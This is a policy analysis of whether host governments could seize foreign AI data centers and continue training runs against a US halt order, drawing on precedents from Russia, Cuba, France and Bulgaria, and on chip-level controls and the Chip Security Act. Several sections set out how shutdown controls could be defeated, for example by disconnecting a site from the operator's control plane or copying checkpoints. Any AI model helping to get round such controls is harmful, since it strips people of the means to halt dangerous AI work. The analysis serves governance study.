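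Ariston, an Italian maker of water heaters, is the main example of a company that got its business back. Putin put its Russian subsidiary under a company in the Gazprom group, not under Rosimushchestvo, and reversed the decision after eleven months. A host government could likewise appoint a state-owned telecom or cloud company to administer a data center, which would give the government engineers as well as legal control.

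Glavprodukt, a large maker of canned meat, is the most relevant case for an American owner. Its founder, Leonid Smirnov, a businessman in California, had not been trying to leave Russia. In October 2024 Putin put the company under temporary administration. The new managers reportedly wrote to prosecutors that the takeover was necessary to supply the army. In March 2025 prosecutors sued, accusing Smirnov of illegally moving money out of the country, which he denied. In July a Moscow court ordered the company transferred to the state, even though American officials had said that Russia's treatment of Glavprodukt would affect efforts to improve relations. Smirnov also had no treaty claim as an American, because Russia never ratified its 1992 investment treaty with the United States.

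Temporary administration under the same decree had different outcomes. Danone and Carlsberg kept title long enough to sell for some money, while Smirnov lost title after nine months and received nothing from the court. The state decided when the administration ended, and owners could not predict the outcome from the decree's text.

### How many companies, and how much they are worth

The law firm NSP's count of foreign businesses that Russia has taken by presidential decree rose from nine in 2023 to 16, according to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Has Nationalized $50Bln in Assets Since Ukraine Invasion* (2025). That count doesn't include the local businesses of Rockwool, a Danish maker of insulation, and CanPack, a Polish-American maker of cans, which Russia put under temporary administration early in 2026, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *Despite the war and asset seizures* (2026).

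The values in the headlines are much larger because they include Russian-owned businesses, which the state often takes through the courts. In May 2026, for example, a Moscow court ordered the nationalization of Rusagro, a large farming company. NSP estimated that the state took about 3.9 trillion rubles ($50 billion) in private assets between February 2022 and June 2025. The Moscow Times (2026) reported that one estimate had reached 6.5 trillion rubles ($90 billion) by June 2026. These totals are rough because, as OSW points out, Russia has no central register of nationalized assets, courts hear some of the cases behind closed doors, and companies are hard to value during a war.

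The KSE Institute (2026), part of the Kyiv School of Economics, used official company registers to count 547 foreign businesses that had left Russia completely by January 12, 2026. The 16 seizures NSP counted equal about 3% of that number, though the two counts have different dates and may overlap. Even in wartime, Russia mostly let foreign owners sell on bad terms and used decrees against a few companies that it had particular reasons to want.

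### The plan to take over abandoned servers

Russia did consider taking computing capacity. In March 2022, after Western cloud companies had begun to cut off Russian customers, the Russian press reported that the digital ministry had met with large domestic technology companies. Participants feared that the country would run out of data storage in about two months. They discussed leasing all spare capacity in Russian commercial data centers and taking over servers and storage that departing foreign companies had left behind.

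No publicly known seizure of a foreign cloud company's data center followed, probably in part because there was little to seize. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had no cloud regions in Russia and served their customers there from other countries, so Russian police could not reach the servers those customers had lost access to. A month later, lawmakers introduced the bill on outside administrators, which would have given the government a more general power to take control of foreign-owned assets, but it failed. By the time Decree 302 granted that power, many foreign technology companies had left. The episode is weak evidence about how a host would treat a large foreign AI campus, because Russia never had one. It does suggest that officials who run short of computing soon consider seizing machines owned by others.

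### From a brewery to a data center

Baltika kept operating under its new management. Its revenue rose from 100.7 billion rubles in 2022 to 109.3 billion in 2023, although it went from a profit to a loss of more than 28 billion. The staff, equipment and recipes were in Russia, and the new president had already run the company for 13 years. After the court ruled for Baltika on the licenses, Carlsberg had no way to stop production in St. Petersburg from Copenhagen. A foreign data center operator may be able to shut down its servers from abroad, and a local ruling that the software licenses are valid would not restore access to a control plane in another country.

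Danone's Russian business still depended on the French company after the seizure. Its recipes needed imported ferments, flavors and colors, which gave Danone some influence over the new managers, according to The DairyNews' *Danone's delicate dance in Russia*, which relies on a Financial Times report. Charlie Cappetti, a Dutch executive from the old team, unofficially did much of Zakriev's job. The prewar managers ran daily operations for months after the seizure, and Danone agreed to keep supporting the business until July 2025 while it learned to make certain ingredients in Russia, according to The Moscow Times' *Danone Seeks to Sell Russian Operations to Chechen-Linked Businessman* (2024). A host government that seized a data center and lost the operator's help could not wait two years to replace it, because a training run might finish in a few months.

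The politics differ too. By 2023 Russia was under heavy sanctions, its relations with the owners' governments had collapsed, and the companies were already leaving, so it had little new Western investment left to scare off. Even so, OSW thought that Moscow had stopped short of a broader nationalization power to avoid frightening investors from other countries. A Gulf state that expects several more shipments of American chips would have far more to lose. Russia wanted to retaliate and, in practice, to reward people close to the Kremlin, so it could accept a badly run brewery. A host that seized a data center to continue a run would need the site to work well from the first day. Glavprodukt is a closer parallel if the army did want its canned meat, but a cannery, like a brewery, can operate without a foreign login.

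A friendlier country could easily use the same legal method. Its government could publish an order on a Sunday, install a new director by Tuesday and leave ownership unchanged, while telling the owner that nothing had been taken. A country with stronger courts would have to allow a challenge, but a court upheld the German ministry's order against Rosneft even though the ministry had not held a hearing. The method depends on having a local company to take over. Where the American operator works through a contract and has few local assets, a new director would control little more than an office and some employees.

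Local staff would be in a difficult position in any country, though a friendly government would be unlikely to go as far as Russia did in arresting the Baltika executives. An engineer who lives in the host state is subject to its criminal law and might be prosecuted there for obeying an order from headquarters to wipe a checkpoint. If the engineer is American, the United States might prosecute them for helping the new manager.

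That conflict would also prevent an American operator from limiting its losses as Danone did. Danone could legally keep supplying ingredients and advice to the people who had taken its company, and its cooperation helped keep the factories running and complete the sale. An American operator under a halt order could not offer the same help without breaking US law, even if it wanted its business back.

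## Governments that overrode a foreign order to stop

In the data center scenario, the host government acts because another government has ordered the data center to stop working. Cuba in 1960 and France in 1965 and 1982 faced American pressure to stop a company's work, and each made sure the work continued. Bulgaria took control of a Russian-owned refinery in 2025 because American sanctions were about to shut it down. Russia's takeovers of Danone's dairies and Carlsberg's breweries were different because no foreign government had ordered them to stop working.

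### Cuba's refineries, 1960

In 1960 the American companies Texaco and Esso (now part of ExxonMobil) and the Anglo-Dutch company Shell refined almost all of Cuba's oil, mostly using their own crude from Venezuela. In February Fidel Castro's government agreed to trade sugar for Soviet goods, including crude oil that Cuba could buy without spending scarce dollars. In May it told the three companies to refine the Soviet crude.

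According to the memoir of Philip Bonsal, then the US ambassador in Havana, Texaco, Esso and Shell were inclined to refine Soviet crude for Cuba under protest and argue the point in court. But in early June 1960 the US treasury secretary, Robert Anderson, told the two American companies that a refusal would fit US policy toward Cuba. All three companies refused. Cuba relied on a 1938 law that required refiners to process crude belonging to the state. The companies read the law as covering only oil from Cuban wells. Cuban officials took over Texaco's refinery in Santiago on June 29 and the Esso and Shell refineries in Havana on July 1.

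The refineries kept running on crude brought by Soviet and chartered tankers. Cuban staff ran the plants with help from Soviet technicians, although American spare parts became hard to get. The dispute spread well beyond crude oil. President Eisenhower cut Cuba's sugar quota on July 6, Cuba nationalized the refineries and other American companies in August, and the United States banned most exports to Cuba in October. A US claims commission later put Esso's loss at about $71.6 million and Texaco's at about $50.1 million, neither of which Cuba has paid.

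Anderson did not need to issue a binding order because the companies followed his advice. Cuba succeeded because a rival superpower could supply everything the owners had withheld, and because Castro was already willing to break with Washington.

### Fruehauf, 1965

The French case involved an ally, the United States, and a court made the decision rather than a minister. Berliet, a French truck maker, had ordered trailers and semi-trailers from Fruehauf-France to export to China. Americans linked to the Fruehauf Corporation of Detroit owned most of Fruehauf-France and held most of its board seats. The United States had an embargo against China under the Trading with the Enemy Act, and US authorities began to investigate the sale. Fruehauf's international arm then told the French company to end the contract, according to *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy* by the law school publisher Quimbee.

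Berliet would not release Fruehauf-France from the contract and threatened to sue. Raoul Massardy, the French company's president, resigned, and the French minority on the board sued the American majority in a commercial court near Paris. The court found that Berliet accounted for 40% of Fruehauf-France's exports and that canceling could expose the company to more than five million francs in damages. More than 600 French employees would lose their jobs if the company collapsed. In February 1965 the court appointed a temporary administrator for three months and ordered the company to complete the contract.

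The American directors objected that a court had no right to interfere in the company's management on behalf of a minority. The Paris Court of Appeal nevertheless upheld the decision in May, reasoning that the company's interests came before the personal interests of its shareholders, even the majority. The administrator carried out the contract. The US Treasury did not punish the parent in Detroit, because it accepted that the parent had lost control of its subsidiary.

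The administrator therefore solved the parent's legal problem as well as Berliet's. An American data center operator might privately welcome the same outcome, since it could tell Washington that the decision was no longer its own. That claim would be much harder to make if the operator could still log in to the machines from California. Fruehauf, in Detroit, could not stop the work in France once the administrator was in charge.

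The case also depended on French directors who were willing to sue. A data center that an American company co-owns with a local partner might have similar plaintiffs, but a wholly owned subsidiary probably would not.

### Dresser France and the Soviet pipeline, 1982

In December 1981 Poland's communist government imposed martial law. President Reagan held Moscow partly responsible, and on December 30 he restricted American exports of equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. But European factories already had some of the American parts they needed and could make others under license. On June 18, 1982, Reagan extended the controls to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that manufactured with American technology under license, even for contracts signed before the December controls. *Taking Peacetime Trade Sanctions to the Limit*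 (Perlow 1983) cites a Commerce Department estimate that the extension affected 7 subsidiaries and about 13 licensees.

Dresser France, a subsidiary of Dresser Industries of Dallas, had the earliest delivery dates. It had agreed to make 21 gas compressors for the pipeline, using technology its parent had licensed to it in 1976. On July 22 the French prime minister's office announced that French companies must honor their pipeline contracts. The U.S. government had meanwhile pressed Dresser to tell its subsidiary to stop. On August 23 the French government served Dresser France with a formal requisition order to finish and deliver the compressors.

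Although France called the order a requisition, it worked as an order to perform, because Dresser France kept its property and managers. Employees who disobeyed faced civil and criminal penalties. On August 26, workers loaded three compressors onto a Soviet ship bound for Riga while French police supervised. According to Appleton's *Dresser Industries* (1984), two hours after the ship sailed the Commerce Department requested an order denying Dresser France all American exports, and got it the same day. The order revoked the company's American export licenses and barred it from any transaction involving goods or technical data from the United States. Later accounts report that Dresser also locked its French subsidiary out of an engineering database in Pittsburgh.

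Other European companies shipped equipment too, and by early October Commerce had issued similar orders against five of them in France, Britain, Italy and West Germany. But twelve days after the first order, Commerce narrowed the ban on Dresser France to oil and gas equipment and technology. Perlow attributes the change partly to concern for John Brown, a struggling British turbine maker. A broad ban might have ruined the company and embarrassed Margaret Thatcher, one of Reagan's closest allies.

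The US commerce secretary estimated that the orders would cost each of four European companies, including Dresser France, between $75 million and $600 million in sales over three years. American companies would lose about $600 million. Dresser asked a US court to block the order against its subsidiary, but the court denied emergency relief.

The governments settled the dispute before any court ruled on whether the controls were lawful. Washington offered to drop them if the Europeans would tighten restrictions on trade and credit with the Soviet bloc. On November 13, eleven weeks after the ship left France, Reagan announced that he was lifting the controls and that the allies had reached a "substantial agreement". Three hours later the French foreign ministry said that France was "not a party" to it. France had always said that the controls were illegal and that the United States should drop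 them without conditions, while Reagan wanted to show that he had gained something in return. Soviet gas began to reach Western Europe through the pipeline in 1984.

France got its three compressors shipped within three days of issuing the order. But Dresser France then lost access to American goods for weeks because it had obeyed French law. The United States backed down partly because its main allies had taken France's side. A Gulf state that overrode a halt order might not have such support.

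### Blocking laws and the subsidiary caught in between

A government can also make it illegal for companies to obey a foreign order, without taking control of anything. Britain did this in the pipeline dispute under its Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, which lets a minister forbid companies to comply with foreign measures that threaten British trading interests. *In the Wake of the Pipeline Embargo* (Cogswell, 1984) reports that Britain and France both told their companies to ignore Reagan's controls, and John Brown went on to export six turbines.

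Such laws are called blocking laws or statutes. Canada passed one in 1985 and the European Union passed one in 1996. China issued blocking rules in 2021. The United States has its own version, which forbids US companies to support a foreign boycott of a country friendly to the United States, as the European Commission pointed out in its protest of August 1982.

The EU's blocking statute forbids companies incorporated in the EU, including the subsidiaries of American companies, to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex, which are mainly American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. A company can ask the Commission for permission to comply if refusing would seriously damage its interests. EU courts may not enforce foreign judgments based on the listed laws, and a company that suffers a loss because of those laws can sue whoever caused it. The annex does not include US export controls, so the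 statute would not cover a halt order based on them unless the EU amended the annex. When the Commission added new American sanctions on Iran in 2018, the change took effect about two months after the Commission proposed it, which would be too slow if the operator could stop a run in minutes.

A 2021 case on the EU law is closer to computing than the pipeline dispute because it concerned a continuous service. Telekom Deutschland had cut off the phone and internet contracts of the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank under American sanctions. The EU's Court of Justice held that the ban on compliance applied even though no American official had given the company an order. A German court could therefore annul the termination, but it had to consider whether the cost would be disproportionate for Telekom, whose group made about half its revenue in the United States. If the annulment stood,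 Telekom could easily restore the service because its network was in Germany and its own staff ran it.

Blocking laws leave the local subsidiary to deal with the conflict between two countries' laws. In 1997 Walmart's Canadian stores took Cuban-made pajamas off their shelves to avoid violating the American embargo. The Canadian government warned that this might break Canadian law, and the stores put the pajamas back, against the parent company's wishes. The dispute was small, but a data center company's local managers would be in the same legal position.

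A company in this position can plead foreign sovereign compulsion, meaning that another government forced it to break American law on that government's territory. Dresser France tried this in 1982. The Reagan administration replied that the company had not shown that it tried to get out of the French order, and that it had acted in bad faith by encouraging France to issue it. The court never settled the point, but an American operator would be unwise to invite a seizure, since Washington could use evidence of the invitation against it.

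A blocking law only binds people within the host's reach, which is its main weakness when the host wants a run to continue. If an engineer in California stops the run, the local subsidiary has not obeyed any order, and the host has nobody in the country to prosecute. The host might still threaten the parent's other local assets, for example through damages claims, but the run would already have stopped.

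### Bulgaria and the Lukoil refinery, 2025–2026

The refinery near Burgas, on Bulgaria's Black Sea coast, can process 190,000 barrels of oil a day and is the country's most important source of fuel. Lukoil, a private Russian oil company, has owned it since 1999. On October 22, 2025, the United States announced sanctions on Lukoil and Rosneft. Bulgarian officials said the sanctions would effectively close the refinery because all its business partners were refusing to pay Lukoil-owned companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Sanctions on Russia's Lukoil Disrupt Bulgaria's Biggest Refinery*.

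On November 7 the Bulgarian parliament expanded the powers of a state-appointed manager over critical assets. President Rumen Radev vetoed the law on November 12, and parliament overrode him the next day. The government then appointed Rumen Spetsov, the head of the tax agency, as special manager of Lukoil's Bulgarian companies, and the US Treasury issued a license allowing the companies to keep operating, according to The Sofia Globe's *US Treasury Dept issues derogation on transactions involving Lukoil entities in Bulgaria*. The license, *General License No. 130* from the Treasury's sanctions office (OFAC), was dated November 14, covered four companies and ran until April 29, 2026. Spetsov took over on November 17.

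Bulgaria displaced the refinery's Russian owner so that Washington would let the refinery run, rather than defying Washington. According to Global Sanctions' *Litasco begins process of ICSID arbitration against Bulgaria over Lukoil Bulgaria sanctions* (2026), the license resulted from the takeover, and the law also barred any challenge to the government's decision in Bulgarian courts. The order to stop came from a third country, whereas in the data center scenario it comes from the owner's home state.

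Lukoil lost control of the companies but kept its shares. Litasco, the group's trading company in Geneva, is the refinery's direct owner and was its intermediary for buying oil until Spetsov ended that role. He said the change saved $8 million in two months, according to BTA's *Lukoil Refinery Saves USD 8 Mln After Removing Intermediary Litasco* (2026). On February 19, 2026, Litasco notified Bulgaria of a dispute under two investment treaties, claiming unlawful expropriation without compensation (Litasco, 2026).

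Litasco also demanded early repayment of a loan of about €400 million to the refinery company. The economy minister, Alexander Pulev, said that the refinery could not afford to pay at once and that paying might have broken the sanctions, because the money could have reached companies in Russia (quoted in the Bulgarian newspaper Duma, *От "Литаско" предложили на новото правителство да вдигнат запора върху сметките*, 2026). Because of the unpaid loan, the refinery could no longer buy crude from companies registered in Switzerland, which left it short of the grades it needed. On July 1 the new government said that operations had been close to shutting down (Mediapool, *Властта видя тежко наследство и при "Лукойл България"*).

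By then Radev was prime minister, and his government had replaced Spetsov with Evgeni Simeonov. According to Economic.bg's *Radev Does Not Guarantee That “Litasco” Will Drop the Arbitration Case*, the government had also narrowed the manager's powers, which had included selling the assets. After Radev met Litasco and Lukoil executives, Simeonov announced that the restrictions would end the next day (Bulgaria's Ministry of Economy, *From Tomorrow, Lukoil Neftohim Burgas will be Able to Purchase Oil*). The government therefore had to negotiate with the owner it had displaced seven months earlier.

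On July 21 Bulgaria's Constitutional Court (2026) unanimously struck down parts of the law. The ruling left only the refinery company under the special manager and allowed owners to appeal his appointment, according to Mediapool's *Конституционният съд оставя само "Лукойл Нефтохим" под властта на особения управител* (2026). Eight days later the cabinet designated two of the other Lukoil companies as important to national security and said the state would keep operational control of the fuel business. Pulev harshly criticized the 2025 law but warned that returning control to the Russian owners would bring sanctions and close the refinery, according to BNT's *The Cabinet designated two companies in the Lukoil Group*.

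S&P Global reported that the refinery was still running in August, with oil under contract until the end of September, and that the government had said it did not plan to nationalize it. Washington renewed the license in April and again in October, the second time until April 24, 2027 (Euronews, *US extends sanctions waiver for Russian oil giant Lukoil*, 2026). Britain, which has its own sanctions on Lukoil, extended a similar license until February 26, 2027 (Mr. Sanctions, *October 28, 2026*).

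A sale may now end the arrangement. On November 25, a consortium led by the American investor Todd Boehly signed a $16 billion deal for Lukoil's international assets, including the refinery (Mediapool, *Бургаската рафинерия е част от сделка за $16 млрд*, 2026). The deal still needed approval the next day (Капрова, *Американски милиардер договори придобиването на международния бизнес на „Лукойл“*, 2026).

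Bulgaria has kept the refinery open for more than a year, but only with licenses that the American and British governments can let lapse.

### How far the precedents apply to computing

These cases suggest an argument that a host could keep an AI run going against an American halt order. It has four premises:

1. The foreign order binds the parent company.
2. The local subsidiary answers to local law, whatever its parent tells it.
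3. The host has a legal tool that overrides the parent.
4. The site works under the host's direction.

All four were true in France in 1965 and 1982, and the work went on. They are not equally secure for a data center.

An American halt order would bind an American parent. Fruehauf and Dresser passed Washington's instructions on to their French subsidiaries, and Anthropic obeyed the order of June 2026 despite disagreeing with it. Washington's legal position would also be better than it was in 1982, when Reagan used a part of the export law meant for foreign policy, not national security. According to Cogswell, the European Commission argued that a state can claim authority over events abroad to protect itself only when its national security is at stake, and that the Reagan administration had not claimed that it was. Washington would almost certainly cite national security in an order to stop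 a dangerous AI system.

The subsidiary's duty to obey local law is also well established. In 1982 the Commission argued, citing a 1970 judgment of the International Court of Justice, that a company's nationality depends on where it is incorporated and has its registered office. On that view, Dresser France was French. This duty helps a host less when the American company has only a contract to operate the site, as at Stargate UAE. Even a local subsidiary may be unable to do what the host orders. Dresser France had a factory, workers and a license to the technology, whereas a cloud company's local subsidiary may employ technicians who replace failed parts but have no authority to start or stop a customer's work.

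Host governments that wanted to override a foreign order to stop have usually had a legal tool or found one. France, a democracy and an American ally, used two different tools against American companies within 17 years, and Britain openly backed France in 1982. But the allies thought Washington's pipeline controls were unjustified, and the controls threatened European jobs during a recession. An ally might want to stop a run too if Washington showed it good evidence that the run was dangerous.

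These tools also worked by directing people. In both French cases, Washington could stop the work only if people in France stopped doing it, and a French court or ministry could order them to continue. Neither a blocking law nor a requisition order to a data center's local staff would prevent the operator from shutting the site down from abroad. The host would have to disconnect the site from the operator's control plane before the operator sent the command, and the machines would have to keep working without that connection.

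The last premise is the weakest for computing. The sites in these cases needed different things from abroad after the government stepped in:

| Case | What the host wanted | What it needed from abroad | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1960 | Continuous refining | Crude oil, tankers, technicians, spare parts | Mostly the Soviet Union |
| Fruehauf, 1965 | One order of trailers | Apparently little | Nobody needed to |
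| Dresser France, 1982 | 21 compressors, of which three shipped on August 26 | American parts and technical data for other work | The United States, once the dispute eased |
| Lukoil refinery, 2025–2026 | Continuous refining | Non-Russian crude, banking, American and British licenses | Traders and the governments that imposed the sanctions |

Trailers and compressors are goods, so once the ship had left France, Washington could punish Dresser France but could not take the compressors back. A training run, by contrast, needs power, cooling, repairs and software authorization until it finishes. The two refineries are better comparisons because they also had to run every day. Both kept going, one with help from a superpower and the other with permission from Washington. A host that seized a cluster, a large group of chips that work together, would need a substitute for whatever the operator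 withheld.

The comparison with goods still works in one situation, where the host cares more about getting a usable model than about finishing the training run. If a recent checkpoint were stored at the site and the host could read it, copying it once could be enough. Washington could punish the operator afterwards, as it punished Dresser France, but it could not recall the copy.

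## Who can stop a run

In 1982 France could keep Dresser's factory working because nobody in Dallas could shut it down remotely. An AI run needs electricity, cooling, working chips, staff, software permissions and a usable model all at once, and no one party controls them all. Anyone who controls one of them can stop the run by withdrawing it, so no party can keep a run going alone if the others want to end it.

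Suppose a run needs six parties, and each is 90% likely to cooperate in a crisis. If they decide independently, the chance that all six cooperate is 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53%. A halt order would make that chance much lower, because it could bind the operator, the AI developer and the chip supplier on the same day.

Stopping a run rarely destroys it, because developers save checkpoints regularly, often at least every few hours. To end a run for good, a party must keep withholding something the run needs or make sure that no usable checkpoint survives.

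### Seven ways to stop a run

| Means | Who holds it | How soon the run stops |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Host, through the grid and fuel deliveries | Seconds to days, depending on backup power |
| Cooling | Whoever runs the building; host, through power and water | Minutes |
| Entry and staff | Host, through police and visas; operator, through its employees | Minutes if someone switches the machines off, much longer if staff only leave |
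| Network links | Host and telecom carriers | At once for users abroad; a training run may carry on |
| Control plane and accounts | Operator, often from the United States | Minutes |
| The AI developer's own commands | Developer | Minutes |
| Export licenses and parts | Washington | Weeks to years |

An operator would find it very hard to keep a data center running if the host cut off its electricity. Batteries usually last a few minutes, and diesel generators, if the site has enough of them, can run for a day or two before they need more fuel. A 200-megawatt site, the size of the first part of Stargate UAE, would burn roughly 50,000 liters of diesel an hour, or a full road tanker about every 40 minutes. The host could turn the tankers back at the gate. On-site gas turbines would not solve the problem, because the gas arrives through the host's pipelines.

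One of Nvidia's recent racks holds 72 chips and draws about 120 kilowatts, as much as 100 American homes, so liquid has to carry the heat away continuously. If the pumps stop, the chips shut themselves down within minutes to avoid damage. The building's owner often runs the pumps and chillers, so a landlord such as G42 might be able to stop a run without touching a server.

People on site can switch machines off, but a walkout is a slow way to stop a run. Meta reported in 2024 that training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, mostly by hardware faults. Software restarted the job almost every time, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times. If an operator called its staff home, a run might therefore continue for days or weeks before faults stopped it.

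Cutting a data center's network connection would immediately stop a model there from serving customers abroad, though it could still serve users inside the country. A training run with all its data on site could continue without the internet. The UAE government could easily order such a cut, because the state owns most of both national telecom companies, e& and du. But the cut would also block the operator's stop command, so whether the run continued would depend on how the operator had set its machines to respond to losing contact with headquarters. Cloud companies usually design running machines to carry on, because they worry more about outages than about seizures. An operator that feared a host government would have reason to set them to stop.

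The operator's staff can cancel a job or revoke an account from anywhere through the control plane. In July 2025, a few days after the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner 49% owned by Rosneft, Microsoft abruptly suspended the company's email and other services. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services about a week later, before the court ruled. The Indian court may have helped, but Microsoft was responding to European sanctions, not to an order from its own government. An American operator under a US halt order could not restore service in Abu Dhabi without breaking US law.

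The AI developer can also cancel its own job without the operator's help. At Stargate UAE, either OpenAI or Oracle could probably stop the run, and Washington could order either company to do so.

Washington cannot directly shut down a data center abroad. It can act quickly through these companies, or more slowly through its licenses for chips, software and spare parts. Installed chips keep computing after Washington revokes a license, but they lose support and replacements, so the cluster shrinks as parts fail.

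### Controls built into chips

Washington's control over hardware works slowly, but it would work much faster if the chips enforced American rules. Researchers and lawmakers have discussed several kinds of chip-level control, which would affect a seized data center in very different ways.

Location verification tells the manufacturer or a government roughly where a chip is. In the common design, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a reply within one millisecond puts the chip at most 150 kilometers from the server. Network delays make the estimate less precise. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*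 (2026).

Location checks are useful against smuggling because they can show that a chip licensed for Abu Dhabi is in Shenzhen. They would do almost nothing in a seizure. The chips would stay in the building Washington approved, under a manager the host government had appointed, and would still pass every check.

A chip with an expiring license would run only while it held a current authorization, which the manufacturer or a government would have to renew, for example every 30 days. The issuer could stop a run by declining to renew, without sending a command. If a host government seized a site at a random point in a 30-day period, it would have 15 days of computing left on average. That would be too little for a training run with months to go, but enough for one that was nearly finished. A shorter license would leave the host less time but would also make hospitals and banks that use the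 same chips more vulnerable to a missed renewal.

A kill switch lets someone turn off a chip remotely. Some chipmaking equipment may already have one. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced lithography machines, had assured officials that it could remotely disable its machines in Taiwan if China invaded. The seizure of a data center would be similar, because a government would take a building full of expensive foreign equipment by force, and the owner would rather lose the equipment than let the new occupant use it. Remote disabling may be harder to apply to AI chips, however, because ASML has few customers and services each machine closely, while Nvidia sells millions of chips that pass through many hands.

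Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025) that its graphics processors (GPUs) "do not and should not have" kill switches. The company argued that a built-in switch would be a target for hackers and would give buyers a reason to distrust American technology. It cited the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. It also distinguished a hardware switch from software that customers choose to install, such as a program that wipes a lost phone.

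Nvidia has a commercial interest in this position. At the time, some American lawmakers wanted controls in its chips, and Chinese officials alleged that it had already hidden some there, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*. Its objection is strongest against a secret switch. It is weaker against a license that the buyer accepts in the contract, though an attacker who broke into the renewal system could still shut down every chip that relied on it. A Gulf government that depends on American chips for its ministries would worry that Washington could do the same, and might buy elsewhere if it could.

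### What data centers have installed in 2026

Data center operators have begun to install monitoring software, but no publicly known system lets the US government switch off an Nvidia chip. The main monitoring tool is Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia announced in December 2025 as an optional service that customers install themselves. It collects data on temperature, power use and errors from each machine and sends them to an online dashboard. Nvidia said the software can read this information but cannot change how a chip works.

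The service became generally available in 2026 and now also checks whether a chip is genuine and unaltered. Nvidia does this with attestation, a cryptographic check that compares a chip's built-in software with an approved reference. Converge Digest reported that the service supports three recent generations of Nvidia chips, but attestation works only on the two newest, Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

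On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool is meant to let customers verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia said it already covered more than 100,000 data center GPUs, a small share of the millions the company has sold. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia gave no date for the requirement. G42 might count as a foreign neocloud, which would bring its chips at Stargate UAE under the requirement, but Oracle, an American company, would not count.

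The requirement weakens Nvidia's distinction between hardware switches and software that customers choose, because some customers will now have to install the tool. The requirement does not give Nvidia a way to stop a run. If a host seized a data center, Fleet Intelligence might show that the chips were still busy, but Washington would need another way to act on that information.

### The Chip Security Act

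The US Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking for advanced chips. A bipartisan group of lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the chips from being smuggled to China. That version also left room for later measures such as remote kill switches, according to Slashdot.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to show whether anyone had illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern". It could be built into the chip or consist of regular on-site audits or inventories. Rehman, who has no legal training,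 thinks the deadlines are much too long given how fast AI is advancing.

In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review. Foster said they had put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes his account more believable.

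In July lawmakers moved to add the bill and two other chip measures to the annual defense bill. China's government objected that the measures threatened global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On December 3 Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed to attach all three measures (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). As of December 5 the bill was not yet law. If the president signs it by the end of the year, the Commerce Department will have until the end of 2027 to impose the requirement.

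The act would do little to help Washington against a seizure. It is meant to detect chips that have moved to a forbidden country, and the chips in a seized data center in a friendly country have not moved. Inspectors would also need the host's permission to enter. If the host refused, Washington would have good reason to suspect something was wrong, but the run would continue.

### When a seizure changes the outcome

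Washington, the operator and the host can each want the run to stop or continue, which makes eight combinations. In the table below, "either" means the immediate result is the same whatever Washington wants. The table treats the operator and the AI developer as one party, since each company can end the run.

| Washington | Operator | Host | Before a seizure | After a seizure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
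| Go | Go | Go | Run continues | No reason to seize |
| Stop | Go | Go | Run continues until penalties or shortages end it | Same, probably with less outside help |
| Either | Go | Stop | Run stops | Run stops |
| Either | Stop | Stop | Run stops | Run stops |
| **Either** | **Stop** | **Go** | **Run stops** | **Run continues, if the host can operate the site** |

Seizing a data center changes whether a run continues only when the operator stops it and the host government wants it to go on. In every other case, either the run is already continuing or the host wants it to stop. To continue a run the operator has stopped, the host must not only take the building but also replace the staff, access keys and parts that the operator provided.

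Anthropic obeyed a halt order in June 2026, which suggests that other operators are unlikely to defy one. If Washington orders a halt to a run that the host values, the operator will therefore almost always want to stop too, which produces the marked case.

The U.S. government's position still affects how well a seizure works. If an operator wanted to close a site because it was losing money, as Jingye did with the Scunthorpe steelworks, and the U.S. government did not object to the host's takeover, the host could lawfully hire American contractors and buy American parts. After a U.S. halt order, those contractors and suppliers could face penalties. The immediate result in the table is the same in both cases, but a run would be much harder to finish under American sanctions.

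### Minutes against days

An operator can cancel a run in minutes, while the fastest takeovers described so far took about a day. Baltika had a new president the day after Russia's decree, and Britain passed its steel law on a single Saturday. Police could reach a data center sooner, but getting there would not give them control of the software.

The technical delay matters less than the time people take to decide. A halt order has to go from a government department to a company's lawyers and executives, then to the engineers who carry it out. In June 2026 this all happened on the same day. The government sent its letter to the company, not to any foreign government, so most of the world learned of the order only when the models went offline. A host government would probably also learn of a halt order only after the run had stopped.

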